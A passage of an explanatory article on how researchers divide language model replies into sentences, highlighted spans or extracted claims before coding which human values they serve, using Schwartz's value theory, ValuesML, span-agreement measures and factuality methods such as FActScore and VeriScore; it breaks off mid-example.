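# Dividing language model replies into sentences, spans or claims to code the values they serve

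## Why a reply is divided before its values are coded

Value coding means recording which values a text serves. Researchers have coded news articles, party manifestos and social media posts this way, and they now code the replies of language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The replies of interest are open-ended: a user asks for advice, the model answers in its own words, and there is no answer key to mark the reply against. A researcher can still record which values the reply serves, such as the user's freedom to choose, someone's health or respect for the law. A value code is a label for the value, if any, that a piece of text serves. A human coder or a second language model working from written instructions may assign it.

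In an invented example, a user wants to take their elderly father's car keys in secret and asks a model for help. The model replies in five sentences.

| Label | Sentence | Value code |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Whether he keeps driving is your father's decision." | autonomy |
| S2 | "Talk to him before you do anything with the keys." | autonomy |
| S3 | "Poor eyesight, slow reactions and sedating medication each raise the risk of a crash." | safety |
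| S4 | "A doctor or an occupational therapist can test whether he is safe to drive." | safety |
| S5 | "Most assessments take about an hour." | neither |

A real coder could disagree with some of these codes. S2 might be coded as simple kindness, and S3 appears to be a medical fact. Both the reply and its codes are invented, which keeps disputes about coding separate from the question of how to divide the text.

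### What counts as a value

Much of this work takes its values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) define basic values as goals that people or groups hold across situations, rank by importance and use to guide their actions. Norms and attitudes are narrower because they usually concern a specific action, object or situation (Schwartz, 2022). For example, wanting one's father not to drive this winter is an attitude, and the value behind it may be a concern for safety.

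Schwartz's 1992 theory has ten basic values. The 2012 revision divides the same range of values into nineteen narrower ones, and coders of text use both lists. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) uses the theory because it is widely adopted in both the social sciences and language processing.

| Ten basic values | Goal | Counterparts among the nineteen |
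|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | self-direction–thought, self-direction–action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | power–dominance, power–resources, face |
| Security | Safety and stability of oneself, one's relationships and society | security–personal, security–societal |
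| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | tradition, humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |

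Autonomy in the car-keys reply comes closest to self-direction–action, which Schwartz and colleagues define as freedom to determine one's own actions. Safety comes closest to security–personal, which means safety in one's immediate surroundings. These matches are loose. For example, a father who crashes also endangers strangers, so a coder might prefer security–societal.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours share a motive and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-direction belongs to a group he calls openness to change, and security belongs to the opposing group, conservation, so a reply about the car keys has to deal with a conflict that the theory predicts. Schwartz writes that people pursue competing values through different acts and at different times, not in a single act. Text may work similarly. A reply can address the father's freedom in one sentence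 and the risk of a crash in the next, and a coder will see this only by examining the parts of the reply.

The borders between values on Schwartz's circle are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz called his partition arbitrary in 1992 because he sees the values as a continuum, like colours. The surveys behind the 2012 revision, with 6,059 respondents in ten countries, support distinguishing nineteen values, but neighbouring values remain close in meaning and coders mix them up. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two of twelve annotators read each of 1,000 Russian texts and chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values. They agreed on 62.4% of the texts.

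Work on chat assistants sometimes uses a much looser definition. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own assistant Claude, counts as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. "Clarity" and "thoroughness" qualify under this definition, though neither appears on Schwartz's lists. The researchers doubt that a model's score on a human value such as hedonism reveals much about the model. This doubt applies less to value codes, which describe what a text serves and make no claim about the model that wrote it. The researchers also report that each of Schwartz's values seems to have an equivalent in their own, much longer catalogue.

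### Presence codes and signed codes

Suppose the reply had contained one more sentence: "He gave up the right to decide when he hid his eye test from you." This sentence concerns the father's autonomy as much as S1 does. A presence code records only that a text expresses a value, so both sentences would receive the code for autonomy. A signed code would also record that S1 supports autonomy and the new sentence opposes it.

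Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained one classifier for whether a value is relevant to a Reddit post and another for its polarity. The polarity classifier showed a very negative stance towards conformity in a forum for vegans and in one for abolishing the monarchy. With the relevance classifier alone, they would have known only that conformity comes up in both forums. Polarity can also be coded by degree. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each reply for one value at a time on a five-step scale, from "strongly opposes" through "neutral" to "strongly aligns".

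Researchers often throw the direction away. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, worked with 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. For each value they found in a sentence, the original annotators had marked whether the sentence portrays the value as (at least partly) attained or constrained. Yeste and Rosso merged the two marks into one code for every sentence *s* and value *v*:

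*y*(*s*, *v*) = 1 if attained(*s*, *v*) + constrained(*s*, *v*) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

After the merger, reports that a forest was saved and that a forest was felled can both count as 1 for universalism–nature. Even before the merger, the marks didn't quite record support and opposition, because a complaint that a factory is poisoning a river presumably shows the value as constrained while fully supporting it.

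There is no single rule for when a value is present either. Under the coding instructions of *VAL-Bench* (2025), any mention or acknowledgement of a listed value counts as support for it, whatever the reply emphasises elsewhere, so the sentence about the hidden eye test would probably count as support for autonomy. Under the instructions to human checkers in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), a text that seems closed-minded does not get the mark for open-mindedness. By the same logic, the eye-test sentence would get no mark for autonomy. Two studies that report how often a value is "present" can therefore be counting different things. The five actual sentences avoid this problem because S1 to S4 each support the value they serve.

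### One list for a whole conversation

The simplest way to code a reply is to leave it in one piece. Huang and colleagues drew 700,000 Claude conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. They then gave each complete transcript to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written most of the replies, to code.

Its instructions were to look for values in four places: where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps to achieve them, promotes values through its own choices and framing, brings in considerations the user had not mentioned, and reframes or redirects a request. The output was two or three sentences of reasoning, followed by either a comma-separated list of labels, each one to four words long, or the word "none". In one published example, a user presses for a text proving that Islam forbids foreign-exchange trading. The assistant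 twice replies that scholars disagree and recommends consulting a scholar. The resulting labels were "epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise".

The lists contained 3,307 different values, with an average of 4.0 per conversation, and only 1.4% of conversations had none. They work well for finding which values appear in which kinds of conversation. For example, "healthy boundaries" appears disproportionately often when people ask for relationship advice. Six reviewers also checked the method on 80 conversations by comparing the lists with the values they would have named themselves, and judged the output sound in 98.8% of cases. This result is reassuring about coverage, though Huang and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The lists do not record how much of each value appears, so the check could not test that.

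The method would presumably return "autonomy, safety" for the car-keys reply, perhaps with a label or two for the helpful tone. If S2 were replaced with a second warning about crashes, the reply would become a lecture on safety with one polite opening sentence, but the list would stay the same. The list doesn't record how much of the reply serves each value, or which sentences do. If a second coder returned "safety, family harmony", neither coder would have a recorded sentence to cite in defence of their list.

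The totals have the same gap. "Helpfulness" is the most common value in *Values in the Wild*, appearing on the lists for 23.4% of conversations. A value counts once per conversation, whether it takes up three paragraphs or half a sentence. Huang and colleagues also coded whether the assistant supports, reframes or resists the user's values (strong resistance occurred in 3.0% of conversations). But each conversation gets only one such code, which covers the user's values and does not give a direction for each value on the assistant's list.

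Other studies code the reply as a whole but record its values in different formats. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned each reply up to five values from a shortened version of the *Values in the Wild* catalogue. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) have language models score short candidate replies 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of the nineteen values. These scores partly show how much a reply serves each value, but a score of 0.5 for security is an overall impression that a reader cannot trace back to particular words.

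### Dividing, coding and counting

Coding a reply by units takes three steps. The researcher first divides the reply into units, which are the pieces of text that receive value codes. A coder then gives each unit one or more codes, or records that it serves no value. Finally, the researcher calculates each value's share of the reply by dividing the number of units coded for that value by the number of units counted.

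The procedure comes from content analysis, the branch of social science that turns texts into countable data. Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* covers "unitizing" and "recording/coding" in separate chapters. The separation matters because the last step counts the units produced by the first, so dividing the same reply differently can change the shares even if the coder's judgments about values stay the same. "No value" is a common result in the middle step, at least in news and manifestos, where about half of the sentences that Yeste and Rosso studied express none of the nineteen values. S5, on the length of an assessment, is an ordinary example of a unit that expresses no value.

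Dividing a reply does not settle every dispute about its values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people to rate the values in social media posts and found low agreement among them. They disagreed even about a short post with almost nothing to divide, whose single point is that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw a concern for equality and nobody saw tradition, but they differed widely on whether it expresses humility.

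A count of units is also an imperfect measure of importance. S1 leaves the decision with the father, and a reader could reasonably think this one sentence matters more than all the others. But someone else can check the count unit by unit, which isn't possible with a single list or grade for the whole reply.

Researchers have used four kinds of unit. A sentence is the most familiar, and S1 to S5 are the sentences of the car-keys reply. A span is a marked stretch of text of any length, such as the words "your father's decision" in S1. A claim is a short statement that makes sense on its own and that someone, usually a language model, extracts by rewriting the text. A perception is a short, self-contained statement that expresses a value and that the coder attributes to the author of the text. Sentences and spans keep the reply's wording, so anyone can find them in the reply. A coder who uses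 claims or perceptions relies on the rewriting to preserve what the reply said.

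## Units cut from the text: sentences and highlighted spans

The most direct way to divide a reply is segmentation, cutting the text into pieces without changing the wording. If the pieces are sentences, software can do most of the splitting. For shorter spans, a coder has to decide which words express the value, and two coders often pick different words.

### Finding the sentences

A sentence splitter is a program that divides a text into sentences. It finds the marks that can end a sentence (full stops, question marks and exclamation marks) and determines whether each one does. For example, a program that cuts after every full stop followed by a space would turn "Dr. Patel can see him at 9 a.m. on Friday" into three pieces: "Dr.", "Patel can see him at 9 a.m." and "on Friday". Requiring a capital letter after the space prevents the cut after "a.m." but not after "Dr.", because surnames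 have capitals too. NLTK, a free Python library, handles this by learning from a large collection of text which words tend to be abbreviations. The splitter then numbers the sentences so that a coder can attach codes to them.

Abbreviations and punctuation differ between languages, so researchers may need more than one sentence splitter. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) used NLTK for tweets in English, Italian and Portuguese, and a separate library for Persian.

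The car-keys reply has five full stops and no abbreviations, so any splitter should return S1 to S5. But chat assistants also write lists, headings, tables and code, and these cause more trouble than abbreviations do.

Suppose the model had written S3 as a list, with the heading "Warning signs", three bullets ("poor eyesight", "slow reactions", "sedating medication") and the closing line "Each of these raises the risk of a crash." The only full stop comes at the end, so a splitter that relies on punctuation would return the whole passage as one sentence. If the researcher also cuts at line breaks, the passage becomes five units, three of which are bare medical terms. A coder who reads each bullet alone would probably decide that it serves no value, while one who has seen the last line might code every bullet as safety, and perhaps the heading too. The same advice could therefore count as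 one unit of safety or as five.

Headings are hard to code even without a list below them. The heading "Respect his independence" expresses autonomy, but it mostly introduces the paragraph underneath, so treating it as a unit counts autonomy twice for one point. In a table, the meaning of a cell depends on its column. "He stops driving" supports safety under "Benefits" but describes the father's loss of freedom under "Drawbacks". Code has full stops inside file names and function calls, where they don't end sentences, and most lines of code don't express a value.

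A researcher could reasonably count each bullet as a sentence, join headings to the text below them and leave code out. Other rules are just as defensible, so it makes sense to write the rule down and check how much the results depend on it. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) ran such a check on messages between people. They split chat histories wherever two hours passed without a message and coded each stretch for Schwartz's ten values. In a pilot with ten chat logs, gaps of less than one hour broke up continuing conversations, while gaps of more than four hours merged separate ones. The results stayed very consistent when they tried other gap lengths. The choice of rule may affect results more for model replies full of bullets, because it can multiply the number of units by five.

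### Sentence coding in ValuesML

The sentences that Yeste and Rosso studied come from ValuesML, a project in which human annotators coded around 3,000 news articles and manifestos of roughly 400 to 800 words each. The annotators worked through each text sentence by sentence. When they found a value, they highlighted the shortest span that expressed it and chose one or more of Schwartz's nineteen values. They then coded the direction as attained or constrained, or left it uncoded.

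One example in the guidelines is "We need to do more to protect the environment", which is labelled universalism–nature, attained. Annotators mark the value as attained because the sentence calls for action to safeguard it, even though nobody in the sentence has protected the environment yet. By the same reasoning, S2 would count as attained self-direction–action, since it urges the user to give the father a say.

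The highlighted spans play a smaller part in later work. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition that used the ValuesML texts, required programs to detect which values each sentence refers to, and then whether the sentence attains or constrains each of them. The English files that Yeste and Rosso describe also label whole sentences, only about 14% of which were originally English. The rest are machine translations from eight other languages. A sentence's label is fairly easy to carry over to a translation, but a span of Turkish words has no exact counterpart in the English version.

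The annotators' marks can also be 0.5, which means unclear. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, count these as presence too, so a sentence the annotators were unsure about counts as much as an obvious one.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, report how many sentences carry values in each of the three parts of the data. Added together, the parts give the following distribution:

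| Values in the sentence | Sentences | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36,167 | 48.7% |
| One | 33,647 | 45.3% |
| More than one | 4,417 | 6.0% |

In the data, 51.3% of sentences express a value, and those sentences carry 1.13 values on average, which gives 0.513 × 1.13 = 0.58 labels per sentence. The labels are very unevenly distributed, with security–societal appearing in 8.6% of sentences and humility in 0.24%.

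These figures suggest that a sentence is usually small enough to isolate a value, at least in news and manifestos. About nine in ten of the sentences that express any value express exactly one. The same may not hold for model replies, because 90% of the sentences come from news articles, which largely report who did what. A reply to someone who asks for advice is more likely to bring in values and weigh them against each other. At the rate in ValuesML, five sentences would carry about three labels, while the car-keys reply carries four.

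Software is much better at detecting that a sentence expresses some value than at identifying which one. The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses cases or raises false alarms. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, a small language model scored about 0.73 at detecting whether a sentence expresses any value, but the best combination of models averaged only 0.332 across the nineteen individual values. Yeste and Rosso used only models that run on one consumer graphics card, so larger models may do better. Rare values also lower the average, because a rare value such as humility counts as much as a common one such as security–societal.

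### Sentences that join two values

The 6% of sentences with more than one value deserve more attention than their number suggests, because a model that has to balance two values may well do so within one sentence. Suppose the car-keys reply had contained the sentence "It's his decision, but with his eyesight he could kill someone." A sentence coder can code it for both autonomy and safety. The reversed version, "With his eyesight he could kill someone, but it's his decision", gets the same two codes. Yet most readers would take the first as a case for stepping in and the second as a case for leaving him alone. They infer from what follows "but" which consideration the writer thinks should win, and codes that only mark which values are present do not record this.

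Signed codes would not help much either. In both versions, the writer acknowledges the father's right to decide and the danger to other people, so a coder could mark both values as supported in each.

Some software makes sentences that express opposing values harder to code. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso place the nineteen values at equal distances around Schwartz's circle and adjust a classifier to lower the score of any combination that contains two values at least eight steps apart. The penalty applies to self-direction–action and security–societal, so a sentence about the father's freedom and the safety of other road users needs stronger evidence to receive both codes than a sentence about two neighbouring values would. Yeste and Rosso penalise such pairs rather than forbid them because they accept that real texts express conflicts and compromises. Their adjusted classifier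 produced labels that fit the theory better, with no loss in F1. The penalty is reasonable for ordinary news, but in replies meant to weigh opposing values, it could hide the conflicts a researcher wants to find.

A researcher can also split such sentences at "but" and code each clause separately. This works for the example above, though many sentences combine two values without a word to split at. For example, "Ask him to book his own driving test" both gives the father control and addresses the danger.

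### Highlighting spans

Span coding gives up on fixed boundaries, so the two halves of the "but" sentence can receive separate codes without any rule about clauses.

The coder now needs a rule for where a span starts and stops. The usual one is to mark as little as possible. In *MFTCXplain*, Trager and colleagues define a span as the smallest segment, either a word or a phrase, that conveys moral sentiment. A coder who applies this kind of rule to the car-keys reply might mark the following spans:

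| Sentence | Minimal span | Value code |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "your father's decision" | autonomy |
| S2 | "Talk to him before" | autonomy |
| S3 | "raise the risk of a crash" | safety |
| S4 | "test whether he is safe to drive" | safety |
| S5 | none | neither |

Even here, coders could disagree about how to apply the rule. In S4, the single word "safe" is shorter and arguably conveys the value by itself. "Talk to him before" stops mid-thought, but dropping "before" would lose the point that the father should be consulted first. On its own, "Talk to him" could just as well be a way to break bad news gently.

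The best size for a span also depends on what the researcher wants to mark. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studies German texts that invoke moral values to back up a demand. It marks values as phrases and demands as clauses or sentences. In one example, a writer calls for a cap on refugees in order to ensure the safety of Germans. The word "safety" expresses the value, while the whole main clause expresses the demand. Under this scheme, S2 is clearly a demand, but no phrase states the value behind it.

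Many of the demands in the texts are implicit. For example, a writer may complain that women earn less than men and leave the conclusion to the reader. In these cases, the annotators wrote out the demand themselves ("Women should be paid equally"). Implicit demands made up 47% of the total, so almost half of these units are not pieces of the original text.

Researchers also have to decide whether spans may overlap. In *The Moralization Corpus*, one phrase can carry several moral labels. Trager and colleagues discouraged their annotators from using the same words for more than one label. This makes it easier to see which words belong to which value, but it can force an artificial choice. A coder who reads S2 as both respectful of the father's autonomy and kind to him would have to split four words between the two, or drop one code.

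The order of annotation also differs. In ValuesML, the annotator highlights a span and then gives it a value. Trager and colleagues asked their annotators to first choose one to three moral labels for the whole tweet, and then highlight the words that had guided each choice. These highlights explain a judgement about the tweet. Counting them as units would be odd, because one label may rest on several separate spans.

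### Measuring whether coders mark the same words

Two coders who divide a reply into sentences work with identical units, so they can only disagree about the codes. Span coders can also disagree about the units. Researchers usually compare their marks word by word (strictly, token by token, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), and three measures are common:

- Jaccard overlap = words that both coders marked ÷ words that at least one coder marked.
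- F1 = 2 × words that both coders marked ÷ (number of words the first coder marked + number of words the second coder marked).
- Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose one coder marks "raise the risk of a crash" (six words) in S3 and another marks "risk of a crash" (four words). Both coders marked four of the six words that at least one of them marked, so the Jaccard overlap is 4/6 = 0.67. F1 is 2 × 4/(6 + 4) = 0.80.

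Alpha also takes the unmarked words into account. The coders disagree about two of the fourteen words, "raise" and "the", so the observed disagreement is 2/14 = 0.143. The expected disagreement is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from all 28 differ. Ten of the decisions are "marked" and eighteen are "unmarked", so this probability is 2 × 10 × 18/(28 × 27) = 0.476. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.143/0.476 = 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

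Now suppose that the second coder had marked "Poor eyesight, slow reactions" instead, which is also four words long.

| Second coder's span | Jaccard | F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| "risk of a crash" | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "Poor eyesight, slow reactions" | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The second choice is sensible, since the father's failing eyesight is what makes him dangerous. Both coders would code S3 for safety, and a study that used sentences would record full agreement. Measured on spans, their agreement is worse than chance. Low agreement on spans can therefore mean that coders see different values in a text, or only that they highlight different words as evidence for the same value.

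Trager and colleagues measured agreement on both the labels and the highlighted words. Their 3,000 tweets carry labels from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into pairs of virtue and vice such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. They could measure agreement only on the Portuguese tweets, which two annotators read, because the other languages had one annotator each. Agreement on the labels was substantial or better, with Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, above 0.6 for every category. For the highlighted words, the Jaccard overlap was between 0.55 and 0.63 and F1 between 0.63 and 0.70. These scores are respectable for such short segments, though the annotators had raised them by discussing their disagreements along the way.

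Agreement on which text to highlight can be far lower. In *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020), at least five people read each of 1,821 short crime stories. They rated how likely the main suspect was to be guilty and highlighted the text that explained their rating, then did the same for how strongly the story's author seemed to believe in the suspect's guilt. Alpha was 0.16 for the highlights explaining the readers' own view of guilt and 0.08 for those explaining the author's view.

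Kreiss and colleagues warn against taking these alpha scores at face value, because readers highlighted only about 15% of the text and alpha treats agreement on what to leave unmarked the same as agreement on what to mark. They therefore also compared the highlights with randomly shuffled ones. Words highlighted by at least half of the readers were more common in the actual highlights than in the shuffled ones, so the agreement was weak but above chance.

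Two features of the study probably lowered it. The readers were not told to keep their spans short, and their highlights ranged from a single character to 1,717. They also disagreed about guilt. Their ratings of one story varied only slightly less than ratings shuffled at random (a mean squared error of 0.0313 against 0.0353 for the readers' own view). People who disagree about whether a suspect is guilty will naturally highlight different evidence. Value coders face a similar difficulty, as the study by Epstein and colleagues showed.

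For a study of model replies, it may be safest to count sentences and use spans as supporting evidence, as ValuesML does. The count then doesn't depend on whether a coder marked "safe" or "safe to drive", and anyone who doubts a code can still check the words it was based on.

### Language models as span coders

Highlighting spans takes people a lot of time, so Becker and colleagues tried using language models instead. They asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, to find phrases that express moral values and assign each phrase to a moral foundation. They tested each model with seven prompts, from a minimal instruction to a detailed one drawn from the annotators' manual.

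F1 never rose above 0.20 when spans had to match the human ones strictly. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of placing boundaries and to the implicit way texts express values. The boundaries are probably the smaller problem, because giving credit for partial matches raised the best score only to 0.22. The models must often have marked different phrases or missed the ones the annotators chose. Detailed prompts helped more than examples.

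The same models did much better at putting demands into words. Two members of the team rated 1,095 of these demands for how accurately they conveyed what the writer wanted, giving an average of 4.27 out of 5. The models did about as well on implicit demands, where they had to write the sentence themselves, as on explicit ones. The ratings aren't directly comparable to the span results, because a rater can accept any wording that gets the meaning right, while a span has to match one an annotator has already chosen. Still, the ratings suggest that language models may be better suited to restating what a passage says than to marking the exact words that say it.

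Trager and colleagues ran an earlier test with two 2024 models, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of GPT-4o (the paper names both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). Jaccard overlap with the human highlights ranged from 0.10 to 0.41, depending on the language, model and prompt. The best result on the Portuguese tweets was 0.34, compared with about 0.6 between human annotators.

The models also highlighted much longer stretches of text than people did, and this alone lowers the overlap. A coder who picked the right sentence, S3, and marked all fourteen of its words would score 6/14 = 0.43 against the six-word span "raise the risk of a crash", slightly above the best result in the test. A model that scores around 0.4 may therefore still be good enough to find the sentence that expresses a value.

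Much stronger models have come out since both tests, and they may follow instructions about short spans more closely. It is less clear that they would agree with human annotators about which phrase matters, because the annotators don't reliably agree with each other.

### Steps that the prompt imposes

Researchers can avoid segmentation altogether by telling the model to write its answer in units. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, did this to study how models move between ethical theories within one answer. They gave 1,200 moral scenarios to GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model had to reason in exactly four steps:

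1. Identify the key moral issue.
2. Consider intentions and context.
3. Evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives.
4. Integrate the analysis into a final judgement.

Another language model then read each step and distributed 100 points among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and Kantian deontology, which judges them by duties. The theory with the most points counts as dominant in that step. The procedure is the same as for coding values, with a step in place of a sentence, although these theories are not values in Schwartz's sense.

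The imposed format makes the answers easy to compare because each has four steps, and so three transitions. On average, the dominant theory changed at 55% to 58% of transitions, and only about one answer in six kept the same dominant theory throughout. With ordinary prose, the proportion of transitions with a change would depend on how finely the researcher had divided each answer.

But the models would often have divided their answers differently. In a preliminary test without a fixed number, 60.9% of answers had four steps, 27.2% had five and 8.2% had three. The researchers chose four because it was the most common number, so roughly four answers in ten had to use more or fewer steps than they otherwise would have. Each step also counts once, however much it contains. If a model would have used three steps for the risk of a crash and one for the father's freedom, the fixed format removes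 the imbalance that a count of units is supposed to measure.

Each imposed step also sets the model a task, which can influence what the coder finds there. Utilitarianism was the dominant theory at step 3 for all three models, although they favoured other theories at steps 1 and 2. The researchers had deliberately kept words such as "duties" and "consequences" out of the prompt, but they concede that "multiple perspectives" may have led the models to weigh costs and benefits. They point out, however, that the other instructions were just as broad and produced no comparable shift. The prompt could still explain part of the result, and testing this would require a second version with different wording or with the steps in another order.

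The car-keys reply cannot be converted into these steps, because the model that wrote it never received the four instructions. A model that had received them would have written a different reply, probably one that opened by stating the moral issue and left out the remark that most assessments take about an hour. The format can also change how good the answers are. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, answers in four steps matched the benchmarks' correct judgements 60.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for free-form answers. Imposed steps suit a study of how models reason when told to reason in steps, but a researcher who wants to know which values an ordinary reply serves has to divide the reply the model would have written without them.

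## Extracting claims: the method taken from factuality checking

Claim extraction, or decomposition, rewrites a reply as a list of claims. It only requires a language model to restate a passage, which models do more reliably than marking its key words. Researchers developed the method to check whether long replies are true. Its rules suit that purpose, but some of them hinder value coding.

### From a reply to a score

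A long reply usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole reply is a poor measure of its accuracy. Verdicts on sentences have the same problem. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for short biographies and found that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A checker could mark such a sentence "partly supported", but people disagree about when that label applies. If the checker instead fails any sentence that contains an error, a biography with one wrong date in each sentence scores zero, the same as one that is wrong throughout.

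FActScore avoids both options by checking smaller units, in four steps:

1. A language model breaks each sentence into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information.
2. A search program finds passages about each fact in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia.
3. A second model judges whether the passages support the fact.
4. The supported facts are counted and divided by the total.

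If *A* is the list of claims in a reply *y*, and *C* is the trusted source, the score of the reply is its factual precision:

*f*(*y*) = (1 / |*A*|) × Σ 1[*a* is supported by *C*], summed over every claim *a* in *A*.

The term in square brackets is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over all the prompts it doesn't decline to answer. Suppose a medical handbook confirms that poor eyesight and slow reactions raise the risk of a crash but doesn't mention sedating medication. S3 then scores 2/3 = 0.67, whereas it would score 0 if the handbook had to support the whole sentence.

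In 2023, human checkers gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search assistant Perplexity AI 71.5%. Checking each biography by hand cost about $4. The best automated version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. Those systems are out of date, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that keeps the same assumptions.

The three assumptions are that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They matter for value coding because a value's share of a reply has the same form as FActScore, with "coded for autonomy" in place of "supported by *C*". The third assumption does not apply, since value coders don't consult a source. The second applies fully, so a claim about the father's right to decide counts as much as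 one about the length of an assessment. The first is the weakest, because people often disagree about which values a text expresses.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain few debatable statements, and they warn that the method does not apply to nuanced, open-ended or debatable content. Even so, five of the 30 unsupported facts they examined from Perplexity AI's biographies were subjective. One was a journalist's prediction, copied by Perplexity AI, that the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements would prove as heroic as his characters. The prediction counted against Perplexity AI's accuracy, but a value coder would probably want to keep it.

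### What SAFE and VeriScore changed

FActScore has two practical weaknesses. Its claims can contain unresolved pronouns, as in "His notable film credits include The Game", which gives a search engine no name to look for. It also rewards short replies, because a reply containing only one correct fact scores 100%.

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, addressed both. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe how it reuses FActScore's extraction prompt and adds two further prompts. One replaces vague references with names, and the other asks whether each claim is worth checking. SAFE looks for evidence with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also introduced a measure that combines precision with recall, which here means whether the reply contains enough correct information. If a reply has *N* claims, of which *S* are supported,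 and a complete reply should have at least *K* supported claims, then:

- Precision: *P* = *S* / *N*
- Recall: *R* = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0

For example, a reply with six supported claims out of eight has a precision of 0.75. If *K* is 10, its recall is 0.60 and its F1@K is 0.67. F1@K depends heavily on *K*, which the researcher chooses. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 95.0 with *K* set to 64 and 66.4 with *K* set to 178.

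Song and colleagues objected mainly to the claims SAFE extracts. These included "3.2 is a number", which doesn't need checking, and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which nobody could check. SAFE also split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with the claim that the museum is a place. Its relevance check was supposed to remove useless claims, but it removed some verifiable ones too.

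Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. They define these as descriptions of a single event or state, including any details of time, place or relation a reader needs to identify it. The extraction prompt gives the model one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that the model can resolve pronouns as it writes the claims. VeriScore skips advice, fiction and subjective opinions. This kind of rule is a verifiability filter, which discards statements that a checker could not show to be true or false.

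Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. However, the annotators were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money. The result is therefore mostly evidence that VeriScore's filter works, and does not show that its claims represent the text better in other respects.

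The filter's effect depends on the kind of text. VeriScore extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of passages from non-fiction books, 0.92 from replies to prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and only 0.03 from short stories, although the stories were the longest texts. Song and colleagues reasonably treat the low figure for stories as a success, but it would be a problem for value coding, because a story about loyalty would yield almost no units to code.

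VeriScore is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds a faster version of it, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

### What counts as one claim

"One piece of information" is a loose definition, and researchers have looked to philosophy for a stricter one. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) combine Bertrand Russell's logical atomism with neo-Davidsonian semantics. Russell held that all facts are built from atomic facts, each of which is a property of an individual thing or a relation between individual things. Neo-Davidsonian semantics, which builds on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on sentences about actions, treats an event as a thing too, so its place, its time and the people involved each get their own statement.

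The two approaches can divide the same sentence differently. Wanner and colleagues divide the sentence "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967". The right-hand column below follows their list, and the left-hand column shows how a list might look using Russell's definition without treating the birth as a separate thing.

| Russell's definition alone | With neo-Davidsonian events |
|---|---|
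| He was born in Gongju. | He was born. |
| He was born in 1967. | His birth took place in Gongju. |
| Gongju is in South Korea. | His birth took place in South Korea. |
| | His birth took place in 1967. |
| | Gongju is in South Korea. |

In logical notation, the first four statements on the right describe one event *e*:

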